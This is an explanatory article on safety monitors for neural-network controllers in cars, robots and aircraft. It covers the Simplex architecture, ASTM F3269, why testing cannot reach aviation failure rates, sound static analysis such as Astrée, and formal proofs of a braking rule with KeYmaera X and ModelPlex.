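# Formal Verification and Source-Code Analysis of Safety Monitors, and Their Limits for Machine-Learned Components

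## Monitors, neural controllers and the reliability they must reach

A safety monitor, sometimes called a guard, a checker or a decision module, is a small program that runs alongside a more capable controller. It checks the controller's commands or the state of the machine, and overrides the controller when a hazard is near. Engineers use a monitor when they want the performance of a controller whose safety they cannot establish in advance. In current work that controller is often a *neural controller*, a neural network that takes in sensor readings and puts out commands for a car's pedals, a robot's wheels or an aircraft's control surfaces. When the monitor intervenes, it hands control to a *backup controller*, a simple and trusted piece of software that may do no more than stop the machine. Keeping a system safe by checking and correcting an untrusted part during operation is called *runtime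 assurance*.

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. A common choice of function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input, W a table of weights and b a list of offsets. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums. A training procedure sets the weights, which usually start out random. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. For a driving network, the examples might be recordings of human drivers. The finished formula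 can have anywhere from thousands to billions of weights, and it contains no line where an engineer specified when the car should brake.

### A monitor that decides when to brake

Suppose a neural network drives a car, and a monitor's only job is to keep the car from hitting whatever is ahead. The monitor uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, the car's speed, and the *guaranteed braking*, which is the deceleration the brakes will deliver even in the worst conditions the designers allow for. Its rule is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches the obstacle.

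*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that checked only for collisions would find nothing wrong, although no command could now prevent one. The monitor therefore has to keep the car out of every state that leads inevitably to a crash. The *verified safe set* consists of the states from which engineers have proved that the backup controller can keep the system safe. For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the set contains every combination of distance and speed from which full braking stops the car in time. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the room.

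The monitor can be small because it does not use information about lanes, traffic lights or the destination. The neural controller handles those.

### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of these parts is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It repeats a short cycle many times a second. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second with guaranteed braking of 5 metres per second squared, which needs 40 metres to stop, and let the cycle run every tenth of a second:

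1. The sensors report an obstacle 60 metres ahead.
2. The neural controller proposes a command, here to hold the present speed.
3. The monitor computes where the car would be at the next check if it obeyed. It would be 58 metres from the obstacle and would still need 40 to stop, so that state lies inside the verified safe set.
4. The monitor lets the command through unchanged. Had the predicted state fallen outside the set, the monitor would have discarded the command and given control to the backup controller.
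5. If the backup controller is in charge, it stays in charge until the car is safely inside the set again, and the monitor then returns control to the network.

About a second later, the obstacle is 41 metres away and the network's command is still to hold the speed. If the car followed this command, it would be 39 metres from the obstacle at the next check, one metre less than it needs to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command while the car still has enough room to brake.

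The argument for safety is that the car starts inside the verified safe set, every command that passes the check keeps it there, and whenever a command fails the check, the car is still in a state that the backup controller can handle. This argument does not depend on how the neural controller works or how good it is. Hobbs and colleagues count this independence among the main attractions of runtime assurance, since engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety proof. The argument does depend on the sensors and on a mathematical model of the car that has to match the real one.

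It also avoids the hard question of whether the network's command was the right one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the difference with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component stops it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the order is wrong or the output is late, the slow routine does the sorting. A correct steering command is often harder to recognise than a sorted list, so Simplex uses a weaker test, rejecting any command that might take the system beyond the range in which the simple controller can stabilise it. Sha gives every other command "the benefit of doubt", so a monitored car may still drive badly or take the wrong exit.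 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, in which the backup controller need not match what the advanced controller can do, and the advanced controller's authority over the machine stays conditional on the check.

The Simplex architecture was originally meant to make software upgrades safe, not to supervise neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to install new control software without shutting down. The usual protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. This caused what they called the upgrade paradox, in which upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, while upgrading a majority brings the system down if the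 new software contains a bug. Simplex instead let the new software run under supervision. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and audience members could rewrite the control program and insert any bugs they liked. The pendulum's performance could improve but not fall below that of the trusted controller. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process. By 2001 Sha was describing it as "using simplicity to control complexity", and Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis written under Sha, generalises it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

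Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have been in use for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the range of conditions in which the 747 laws can stabilise it.

In recent versions, the monitor supervises a learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, ran Simplex on a path-following wheeled robot with a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each cycle, so checking need not slow a machine down. The drawback is that a verified safe set is nearly always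 smaller than the set of states that are really safe, and the smaller it is, the earlier the monitor takes control from a network that was operating safely.

A monitor must also keep working when the component it monitors fails. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested neural controllers on a pendulum and a small rover, and split a single computer into two isolated parts. One part ran the networks under Linux, along with the third-party code that machine-learning software needs. The other held the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors. If the networks' side crashes, suffers a cyber-attack or responds late, the system can switch to the backup controller. Without this isolation, a fault in the neural software could disable the monitor even if the monitor's own code had been proved correct.

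### ASTM F3269 and where the burden of assurance falls

In May 2016 a student pilot turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity lost consciousness over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had been in service on the F-16 for less than two years. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this case because it is an example of runtime assurance in which a human takes the place of the neural controller.

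The same system is the first worked example in F3269, the standard that made the pattern an aviation practice. ASTM International, a standards body, published the first edition in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Aviation authorities ordinarily expect developers to build all safety-relevant software under a demanding process and to produce the evidence as they go. F3269 offers an alternative for a *complex function*, its term for any component that has not gone through such a process. The reason may be that the component uses machine learning, that it is a pilot, or that its source code is unavailable.

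The burden then moves to the parts around the complex function. ASTM requires assurance, meaning sufficient evidence of rigour, for four of them: an input manager that validates incoming data, the safety monitor, the switch, and the recovery function, which is F3269's name for the backup controller. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (including the chair of the group that revised the standard), explains how much assurance is needed. The developer first works out what level the complex function would have needed under the normal process, and the surrounding parts must reach that same level. If the function's failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor has to meet the strictest level. Runtime assurance therefore keeps the same standard of evidence but applies it to smaller components that can perhaps meet it, instead of to the complex function, which cannot.

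The designer must also compute the limits of this protection. Let D_R be the set of operating conditions in which at least one recovery function provably works, and D_M the set in which at least one monitor provably detects trouble. The system's coverage is their overlap, D_R ∩ D_M, and ASTM forbids using the system outside it. For example, a braking monitor whose sensor has a range of 80 metres must not be used on a road where the car needs 120 metres to stop, even if the brakes work.

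ASTM recommends that the designer set the threshold for intervention so that false alarms stay at an acceptable rate, and that the designer not use the monitor to excuse a poorly designed complex function. A network that proposed something dangerous every few seconds would leave the backup controller in charge for most of the journey, and the car would brake too often to be useful.

### Why testing cannot carry the load

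Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot show a neural controller to be safe enough, because the permitted failure rate is too low. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. For a modern airliner, that is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the permitted rate is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

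If a system has run for n hours without a failure and there is no other evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another n hours without one at about 50–50. The same figure follows from assuming that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of m more failure-free hours is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. By this formula, a fleet with 10,000 failure-free test hours has about one chance in 100,000 of running for the next billion hours without a failure. Even odds would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than a century, and any change to the software during that time would put the earlier results in doubt.

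It is less settled whether cars need to be as safe as airliners. Americans suffer a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven. A target of one death per billion miles, at an average of 30 miles per hour, comes to very roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept it. They cite Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. If self-driving cars have to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the requirement meets or exceeds that for airliners, though those multiples are a guess about what the public would tolerate. Even the laxer target would require some ten million hours without failure for even odds, which is over 1,000 years of nonstop driving for a single car.

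Testing alone cannot give enough confidence to certify an airliner, so the rest comes from examining the design. If engineers understand how a system works and have good reason to be 95% confident that it has no faults, then n failure-free hours of testing support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours, by a method Bloomfield and Rushby call conservative Bayesian inference. A new aircraft type might need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few are flying. Predicting that takes 10,000 hours of testing, which is feasible, and the first year's record then supports the prediction for the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this year-by-year extension when it rests on tests and experience alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when justified confidence in the design comes first.

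A neural controller offers no such starting point. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand its inner workings as well as required. They still allow learned components, but trust them as little as possible and rest the strong claims on conventionally engineered guards, whose design a person can read and reason about. Other researchers try to establish properties of the networks themselves, and Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two approaches. Either way, confidence at the level of 10⁻⁹ requires understanding the design, and the braking monitor is simple enough to understand.

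### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the work of understanding a design into *verification* and *validation*. Verification establishes whether a component meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do or must never do. Validation establishes whether that specification is the right one. Hobbs and colleagues give the traditional questions for the two tasks as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?", respectively.

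For the braking monitor, verification means showing that the program brakes in every situation where the rule requires it, including when a number overflows or a sensor reading arrives late. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into showing that the specification satisfies the safety requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any code serving no requirement is harmless. Their example of such code is a mathematical library that a developer installs whole to use a few functions.

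In principle, verification can be perfectly accurate because it compares two precise objects, whereas validation compares a precise object with the world. Someone has to judge whether stopping short of an obstacle is enough when the obstacle is an oncoming lorry, and whether the guaranteed braking figure holds on every surface the car will meet. If that figure came from tests on dry tarmac, the monitor will brake too late on ice, even if its code has been verified. Bloomfield and Rushby regard such assumptions about the environment as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

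## What static analysis of source code can show

Static analysis uses a tool to examine a program's source code without running it. Because the tool works from the program's instructions, it can reach conclusions about how a braking monitor responds to every possible set of sensor readings, whereas a single test shows only how the monitor responds to one set.

Static analysis covers three kinds of tool, which Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010), in *Astrée*, distinguish by what their results guarantee. *Coding-rule checkers* look for departures from a style guide, such as the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) rules for the C programming language, without working out what the program will do when it runs. *Bug-finders* do work this out, but they take shortcuts, such as skipping code that is hard to analyse or ignoring some possible executions. They catch many real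 errors but can miss others, so a clean report does not prove that the program has none. A *sound analyser* never misses an error of the kinds it covers, given its assumptions, so a clean report proves that the program contains no such errors. In exchange, it raises *false alarms*, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur.

Most sound analysers look for *runtime errors*, operations whose result is either undefined or impossible for the machine to represent. Examples are dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list, and *overflow*, in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it.

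### Why a sound analyser must over-approximate

No tool can flag every real error in every program and nothing else. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a program will ever divide by zero. A programmer could then write a program that runs this tool on its own source code, divides by zero if the answer is "safe", and stops without dividing by zero if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong, so no such tool can exist. This result goes back to the work of Church, Gödel and Turing in the 1930s, and similar arguments apply to almost any question about how programs behave.

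A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle try every case, but two 32-bit sensor readings alone have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion per second. A monitor that stores earlier readings has many more combinations to try.

*Abstract interpretation*, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in the 1970s, replaces the exact set of values that a variable can take with a simpler set that is certain to contain them all. If no value in this larger set causes an error, no real value does either. The analyser has to raise an alarm if any value in the set would cause an error, even though the program may never produce that value.

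### Intervals and an overflow in the braking monitor

The simplest such set is an interval, which consists of a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose the braking monitor computes the stopping distance as v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the guaranteed braking. The engineers declare that v lies between 0 and 70 metres per second and b between 3 and 9 metres per second squared. The analyser then does the program's arithmetic on intervals instead of single numbers:

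1. Since v is in [0, 70], v² is in [0, 4900].
2. Since b is in [3, 9], 2b is in [6, 18]. This interval does not contain zero, so the division is safe.
3. The quotient is largest when 4900 is divided by 6, so the stopping distance is in [0, 817] metres, to the nearest metre.

Now suppose the program stores the distance in centimetres as an unsigned 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 65,535. The interval reaches about 81,700 centimetres, so the analyser correctly warns of an overflow. On many machines the stored number would start again from zero after 65,535 and end up at about 16,100. The monitor would then use a stopping distance of 161 metres when the car needs 817, and would brake far too late.

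Tests could easily miss this overflow, because even with the weakest braking it begins only above about 63 metres per second (226 kilometres per hour). With braking above about 3.7 metres per second squared, it does not happen at any speed in the declared range.

One repair is to have the monitor brake at once at any speed above 60 metres per second, so that the formula runs only at 60 or below. The analyser follows the two branches of this speed test separately. On the branch with the formula, v is in [0, 60], so the distance is at most 600 metres, or 60,000 centimetres. That value fits, so the warning disappears. The analyser has now proved that this calculation cannot overflow for any speed and braking figure in the declared ranges.

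### The Ariane 5 overflow

An overflow of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, less than a minute into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation. The unit's software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. A standby unit running identical software had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

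The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow during conversion and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal-velocity variable on Ariane 4, which used almost the same unit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers verify the range of values of any internal variable in the flight software, which interval analysis computes.

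A sound analyser would have raised an alarm at the faulty conversion if given Ariane 5's speeds, but it might have passed the same code, correctly, if given Ariane 4's. The declared ranges are therefore assumptions that engineers have to recheck whenever the machine changes. For example, the proof that the braking monitor cannot overflow no longer applies if the monitor is installed in a car whose brakes deliver less than 3 metres per second squared.

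### How false alarms arise and how to remove them

Interval analysis loses information when one variable depends on another. Suppose the monitor copies the speed v with the instruction x = v and later divides by v − x + 1. Since x equals v, the divisor is always 1. But interval analysis keeps a separate range for each variable and does not record that they are equal. With v and x both in [0, 60], it places v − x in [−60, 60] and v − x + 1 in [−59, 61]. That interval contains zero, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

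To remove the false alarm, the analyser needs a richer *abstract domain*, the kind of description it uses in place of exact values. The *octagon domain* records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. After x = v, the domain records v − x ≤ 0 and x − v ≤ 0, so v − x must be zero. The divisor is then 1, and the analyser raises no alarm.

Richer domains take longer to compute. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, considered polyhedra, which can express any linear inequality. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of variables for polyhedra, and with the cube of that number for octagons. Octagons were still too slow for a program with 10,000 variables, so the team applied them only to small groups of variables that the code used together, about four at a time. In one program,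 400 of 2,600 such groups improved the result.

Simple algebra is sometimes enough to make an analysis more precise. If X is in [0, 1], evaluating the terms of X − 0.2X separately gives [−0.2, 1], while first simplifying the expression to 0.8X gives the correct range, [0, 0.8]. Miné (2006), in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, reports that such symbolic methods removed up to hundreds of alarms from the analysis of flight-control programs, and in two cases left no alarms.

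Loops need extra care because a monitor repeats its cycle for as long as the car is running. The analyser has to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Suppose the monitor smooths noisy speed readings by computing s = 0.9s + 0.1v in each cycle, starting from s = 0, with v in [0, 60]. After one pass s is at most 6, after two it is at most 11.4, and the limit keeps rising towards 60 without reaching it. Instead of computing a new limit for every pass, the analyser uses *widening* to jump to a value from a preset list, such as 100, and checks whether it holds. If s is at most 100 before a pass, it is at most 0.9 × 100 + 6 = 96 afterwards, so s never exceeds 100. The limit found this way is looser than the true one, but it is usually good enough to rule out an overflow.

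### Astrée on Airbus flight-control code

Even a low rate of false alarms can make a sound analysis impractical. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* puts the usual rate for general-purpose tools at 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. A rate of 1% would still produce 1,000 alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Engineers who want a proof cannot ignore any of them. After each alarm, the analyser considers only the executions in which that error did not occur, so a real error can hide later ones. For example, writing past the end of a list might set a neighbouring variable to zero and cause a later division by zero, which the analyser would not report separately.

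Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building Astrée in 2001 to eliminate false alarms for one family of programs, the C code that controls aircraft. Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false, find its cause and refine the analyser. On a program of 132,000 lines, they cut the alarms from 1,200 to 11. The analysis took an hour and 40 minutes, or 40 minutes when it reused only the octagons that had helped before. According to the École Normale Supérieure, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, had no runtime errors, taking an hour and 20 minutes on a PC and producing no alarms.

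Later analyses covered larger programs. Monniaux, in *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, reports that analyzing 380,000 lines of more complex flight-control code took ten and a half hours and produced no false alarms. Airbus used Astrée on the A380's flight-control software before the aircraft's maiden flight in April 2005. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that this analysis took 14 hours and also produced no false alarms.

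Most of these results come from Astrée's own developers, who could change the tool whenever it fell short. *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (Delmas and Souyris, 2007) describes Airbus engineers' experience with the tool. Each run on their program of about 200,000 lines took around six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Many came from one piece of code, used in many places, that made the computed ranges grow enormously. No existing setting could fix this, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. The engineers then configured the tool to treat each position in certain lookup tables as a separate case, which reduced the number to 11.

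At least one of those 11 pointed to a real error. The program checked that two inputs were each at least 25 and then divided by their sum. But the inputs were live and could change between the check and the division, so the program could still divide by zero. Kästner and colleagues later counted all 467 alarms as false, which does not fit the engineers' account. The braking monitor would have a similar fault if it read a sensor once to check the value and again to use it. A test would expose this only if the value changed between the two reads.

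The engineers eventually reached zero alarms. Their experience suggests that non-specialists can use a sound analyser on real code but may need help from its developers when the code contains something new.

### Bounds on execution time and memory

A monitor is of little use if it reaches the right decision too late. If the braking monitor runs every tenth of a second, engineers need an upper bound on its *worst-case execution time*, the longest one cycle can take. Timing the program during tests gives only the longest time observed.

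Airbus used to time small pieces of code under the worst starting conditions and add up the results. Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues (2005), in *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program by Abstract Interpretation*, explain that this stopped working on modern processors, where the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it. For example, data may already be in the *cache*, a small, fast memory, or the processor may have to fetch it from slower memory. Engineers could no longer be sure which starting conditions were worst, and assuming the worst for every piece gave totals too high to be useful.

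aiT, a tool from the German company AbsInt, analyses a compiled program to find an upper bound on its running time. It first works out the possible values in the processor's registers and the maximum number of passes through each loop. From these it determines which data are certain to be in the cache, how long each block of instructions can take, and which path through the program is slowest. Engineers have to supply any limit the tool cannot find, and the bound is only as reliable as the limits they supply.

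For one Airbus program, the computed bounds were typically about 25% above the longest measured times, and for another about 50%. The true worst case lies between the longest measured time and the computed bound. Souyris and colleagues attribute part of the larger gap to the difficulty of creating near-worst conditions in a test, so the bounds may be closer to the true worst case than they appear. AbsInt states that Airbus has used aiT for twenty years, including on the A380's flight-control software.

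The same approach works for memory. A program keeps the temporary data of its unfinished functions in an area called the stack, and programmers usually have to reserve space for it in advance. If the stack outgrows that space, the program can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. *Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Heckmann and Ferdinand, 2007) describes a tool that follows the stack's growth along every path through the program and reports the maximum. Repeated measurement is not guaranteed to find this maximum.

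### Why small control programs suit the method

The Airbus programs have a simple structure. They read their inputs, compute new values, write their outputs, wait for the next tick of a clock and start again. Blanchet and colleagues list several restrictions that make such code easier to analyse:

- The programs never request extra memory while running, so the analyser can list every variable in advance.
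- No function calls itself, so the analyser can treat each call as if the function's code stood at that point.
- Engineers can state the range of each input from the hardware, and a limit on how long the system will run.

Loops with a known maximum number of iterations also make it possible to bound execution time. Outside this family of programs, results can be much worse. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently.

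The braking monitor fits the family well because it has a few inputs with physical limits, one main loop and no need for extra memory. It would also be far smaller than the flight-control programs. Regulators are likely to take the results seriously, since Miné and Delmas report that certification authorities recognise sound static analysis as a reliable method for certifying aircraft software. Code that runs a neural network can also be free of runtime errors, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

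### What freedom from runtime errors leaves open

Engineers can look for runtime errors without first writing a specification, because no program should divide by zero, whatever its purpose. Blanchet and colleagues count this as an advantage, since formal specifications are expensive. It also means the analysis uses no information about what the monitor is for.

If a programmer types v²/(4b) instead of v²/(2b), the analyser raises no alarm, because with speeds up to 60 metres per second the result never exceeds 300 metres and nothing overflows. But at 20 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the monitor computes a stopping distance of 20 metres when the car needs 40, and the car hits the obstacle. A bad repair of the earlier overflow would be just as hard to detect. Replacing every speed above 60 with 60 would remove the warning, but a car travelling at 70 metres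 per second could need 817 metres to stop, and the monitor would allow for only 600.

Astrée can also check *assertions*, conditions that engineers write into the program. For example, they could assert that the brake command is on whenever the distance to the obstacle is less than v²/(2b). Someone would first have to decide that this is the right condition, and Astrée might still fail to prove it, because intervals and octagons cannot express a relation that involves squares and quotients. Showing that the monitor brakes whenever its rule requires usually takes a fuller specification and a formal proof.

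## What formal proof can show about a monitor

A formal proof of a program is a chain of logical steps from the program's instructions to a stated conclusion about its behaviour, written precisely enough for a machine to check every step. For the braking monitor, the conclusion could be that the brake command is on whenever the rule requires it, at every speed and distance in the declared ranges. A proof attempt would fail if a programmer had typed v²/(4b) instead of v²/(2b), an error that a search for runtime errors misses.

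### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The specification of a piece of code usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true before the code runs, and the *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. The proof must show that the postcondition holds at the end of every run that starts with the precondition true.

Suppose a sensor gives the monitor a list of n distances, one for each object ahead, and a loop has to find the smallest. The precondition is that the list contains at least one distance. The postcondition is that the result, m, is one of the distances and that none of them is smaller. The loop starts with m equal to the first distance, goes through the rest in order, and sets m to each distance that is smaller than the current m.

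To prove this, engineers need an invariant, and here a suitable one is "m is one of the k distances examined so far, and none of those k is smaller". The proof then has three steps:

1. At the start, the loop has examined one distance and m is equal to it, so the invariant holds for k = 1.
2. If the invariant holds for k distances, it also holds for k + 1, because the loop replaces m if the next distance is smaller and keeps m if it is not.
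3. The loop stops when k = n, and for k = n the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

This covers lists of every length. If the loop stopped one distance too early, the third step would fail, because the invariant would not cover the last distance. A test would reveal the mistake only if the nearest object came last in the list.

A static analyser such as Astrée also finds invariants, but only those its abstract domains can express. In a program proof, the invariant can be any condition that someone can write down, and finding the right one is often the hardest part of the proof.

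Engineers can write the proof themselves in a *proof assistant*, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or PVS. In Rocq and Lean, a small component called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Other tools search for the proof automatically. The programming language Dafny uses an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a formula involving logic and arithmetic can be true. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users still often have to supply loop invariants and other hints when the solver fails. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes the same trouble with a similar language, F*, in which it is easy to write something that keeps the solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish.

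### Deductive proof and model checking

The proof about the loop is *deductive*, meaning it uses logic to cover all lists at once. *Model checking* instead examines every state that a finite model of the system can reach.

Model checking suits the logic that switches between controllers. Suppose a model records only whether the network or the backup controller is in charge, whether the car is inside the verified safe set, and whether the latest sensor reading arrived on time. That gives eight combinations, and a model checker can follow every possible order of events among them. If the monitor could return control to the network while a reading was late, the tool would print the sequence of events that led to it. Engineers do not have to find an invariant. But each added variable multiplies the number of states, and speed and distance vary continuously, so no finite list can contain all their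 values.

*Reachability analysis* handles continuous motion by computing a region that is certain to contain every state the machine could reach in the next few moments. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) compares it with deductive proof. Reachability analysis can use more realistic models of a car, including the forces on its tyres, and needs less human help. But its guarantee extends only as far ahead as the computation, which the car has to repeat in every control cycle. A deductive proof can cover unlimited time, and engineers finish the difficult part before the car moves, so the monitor only has to evaluate a formula during driving.

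### A braking rule that holds for any controller

Suppose the monitor runs its check at least once every ε seconds, the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least b, and the car cannot accelerate at more than A. The car is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The monitor lets the network's command through only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

and otherwise applies full braking.

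The first term, v²/(2b), is the stopping distance. The rest allows for what the car might do before the next check. To see where it comes from, call d − v²/(2b) the *margin*, the distance that would be left in front of the car if it braked fully from now on. The car can stop in time as long as the margin is above zero. Between two checks, the margin can shrink only by a limited amount:

1. The car travels farthest if it accelerates at A for the whole interval, in which case it covers εv + Aε²/2.
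2. Every metre it travels takes one metre off d.
3. Every metre it travels while accelerating at A also raises v² by 2A, which adds A/b metres to the stopping distance.
4. Each metre therefore costs at most A/b + 1 metres of margin, and the whole interval costs at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

If the check passes, the margin is larger than this amount, so it stays above zero up to and including the next check. If the check fails, the car brakes. Each metre it then travels reduces d by one metre and the stopping distance by at least one metre, so the margin does not shrink. "The margin is above zero" is therefore an invariant. If it is true when the car sets off, it stays true. Since the stopping distance is never negative, d also stays above zero, and the car never reaches the obstacle.

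For a car at 20 metres per second with guaranteed braking of 5 metres per second squared, a maximum acceleration of 3 and a check every tenth of a second, the rule requires 40 + 1.6 × 2.015, or about 43.2 metres. If the network were certain to command the present speed and the car to obey exactly, 42 metres would be enough. With the extra 1.2 metres, the guarantee holds whatever the network commands, even if it commands full acceleration immediately after the check or alternates between braking and accelerating until the next one. The required distance grows with the time between checks, and with one check a second the same car would need 74.4 metres.

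The proof depends on the network only through A, a limit of the engine, so it would still be valid if a random number generator chose the commands. The monitor would often brake earlier than necessary, but the car would not hit the obstacle as long as the assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the obstacle were true.

### Proofs that join software to physics

The braking proof combines a program, which makes decisions at separate moments, with a car, which moves continuously. Ordinary program logic has no way to express the motion. *Differential dynamic logic*, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, does. It describes the whole system as a *hybrid program*, in which differential equations stand alongside ordinary instructions. One cycle of the braking car looks like this:

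1. If the braking inequality holds, the program may set the acceleration a to any value from −b to A. This arbitrary choice represents the neural controller.
2. Otherwise, the program sets a to −b.
3. The car moves for any length of time up to ε, following the equations d′ = −v and v′ = a, where the prime means "rate of change". The speed cannot fall below zero.

The complete model repeats this cycle any number of times. If α is a hybrid program and P a condition, the formula [α]P means that P is true at the end of every possible run of α. The safety theorem is that if the margin d is above zero at the start, then [α](d > 0) is true, where α is the complete model. A run can end after any number of cycles or partway through one, so the theorem covers every moment of the journey.

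KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Platzer's group, handles proofs in this logic. Given an invariant, it breaks the claim about motion into claims about arithmetic, such as one comparing the margin with the most it can shrink in one interval.

But the theorem is about a model, while the car runs separate software that may include a neural network nobody has modelled. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, narrows this gap by turning the proved model into checks that the car runs as it drives. Lin and colleagues describe two kinds of check. A *controller monitor* tests whether the proved model allows the proposed command. A *model monitor* tests whether the car is moving as the model predicts. For example, after a tenth of a second of full braking, the car should have slowed by at least 0.5 m/s. If it has slowed by only 0.1 m/s because the road is icy, the model monitor detects that the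 proof's assumptions no longer hold, although by then the car may be too close to stop.

ModelPlex's checks still use exact real numbers, which a processor cannot store. VeriPhy, a toolchain that builds on KeYmaera X and ModelPlex, extends the proof to machine code. It replaces each real number with a pair of machine integers that enclose it, and treats a check as failed if the interval between them is too wide to determine the result. It then compiles the program with CakeML, a compiler whose developers have proved that its output behaves as the source program does. Together, these proofs connect the differential equations to the processor's instructions.

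Lin and colleagues tested a ModelPlex monitor in a racing-car simulator, with a neural network they had trained to imitate a conventional steering controller. The monitor checked whether the car could still reach the next point on its planned route at a permitted speed. They found that disturbances missing from the model made it hard for the car to pass this check every time. A fallback controller that slowed the car after every small violation would disrupt the driving.

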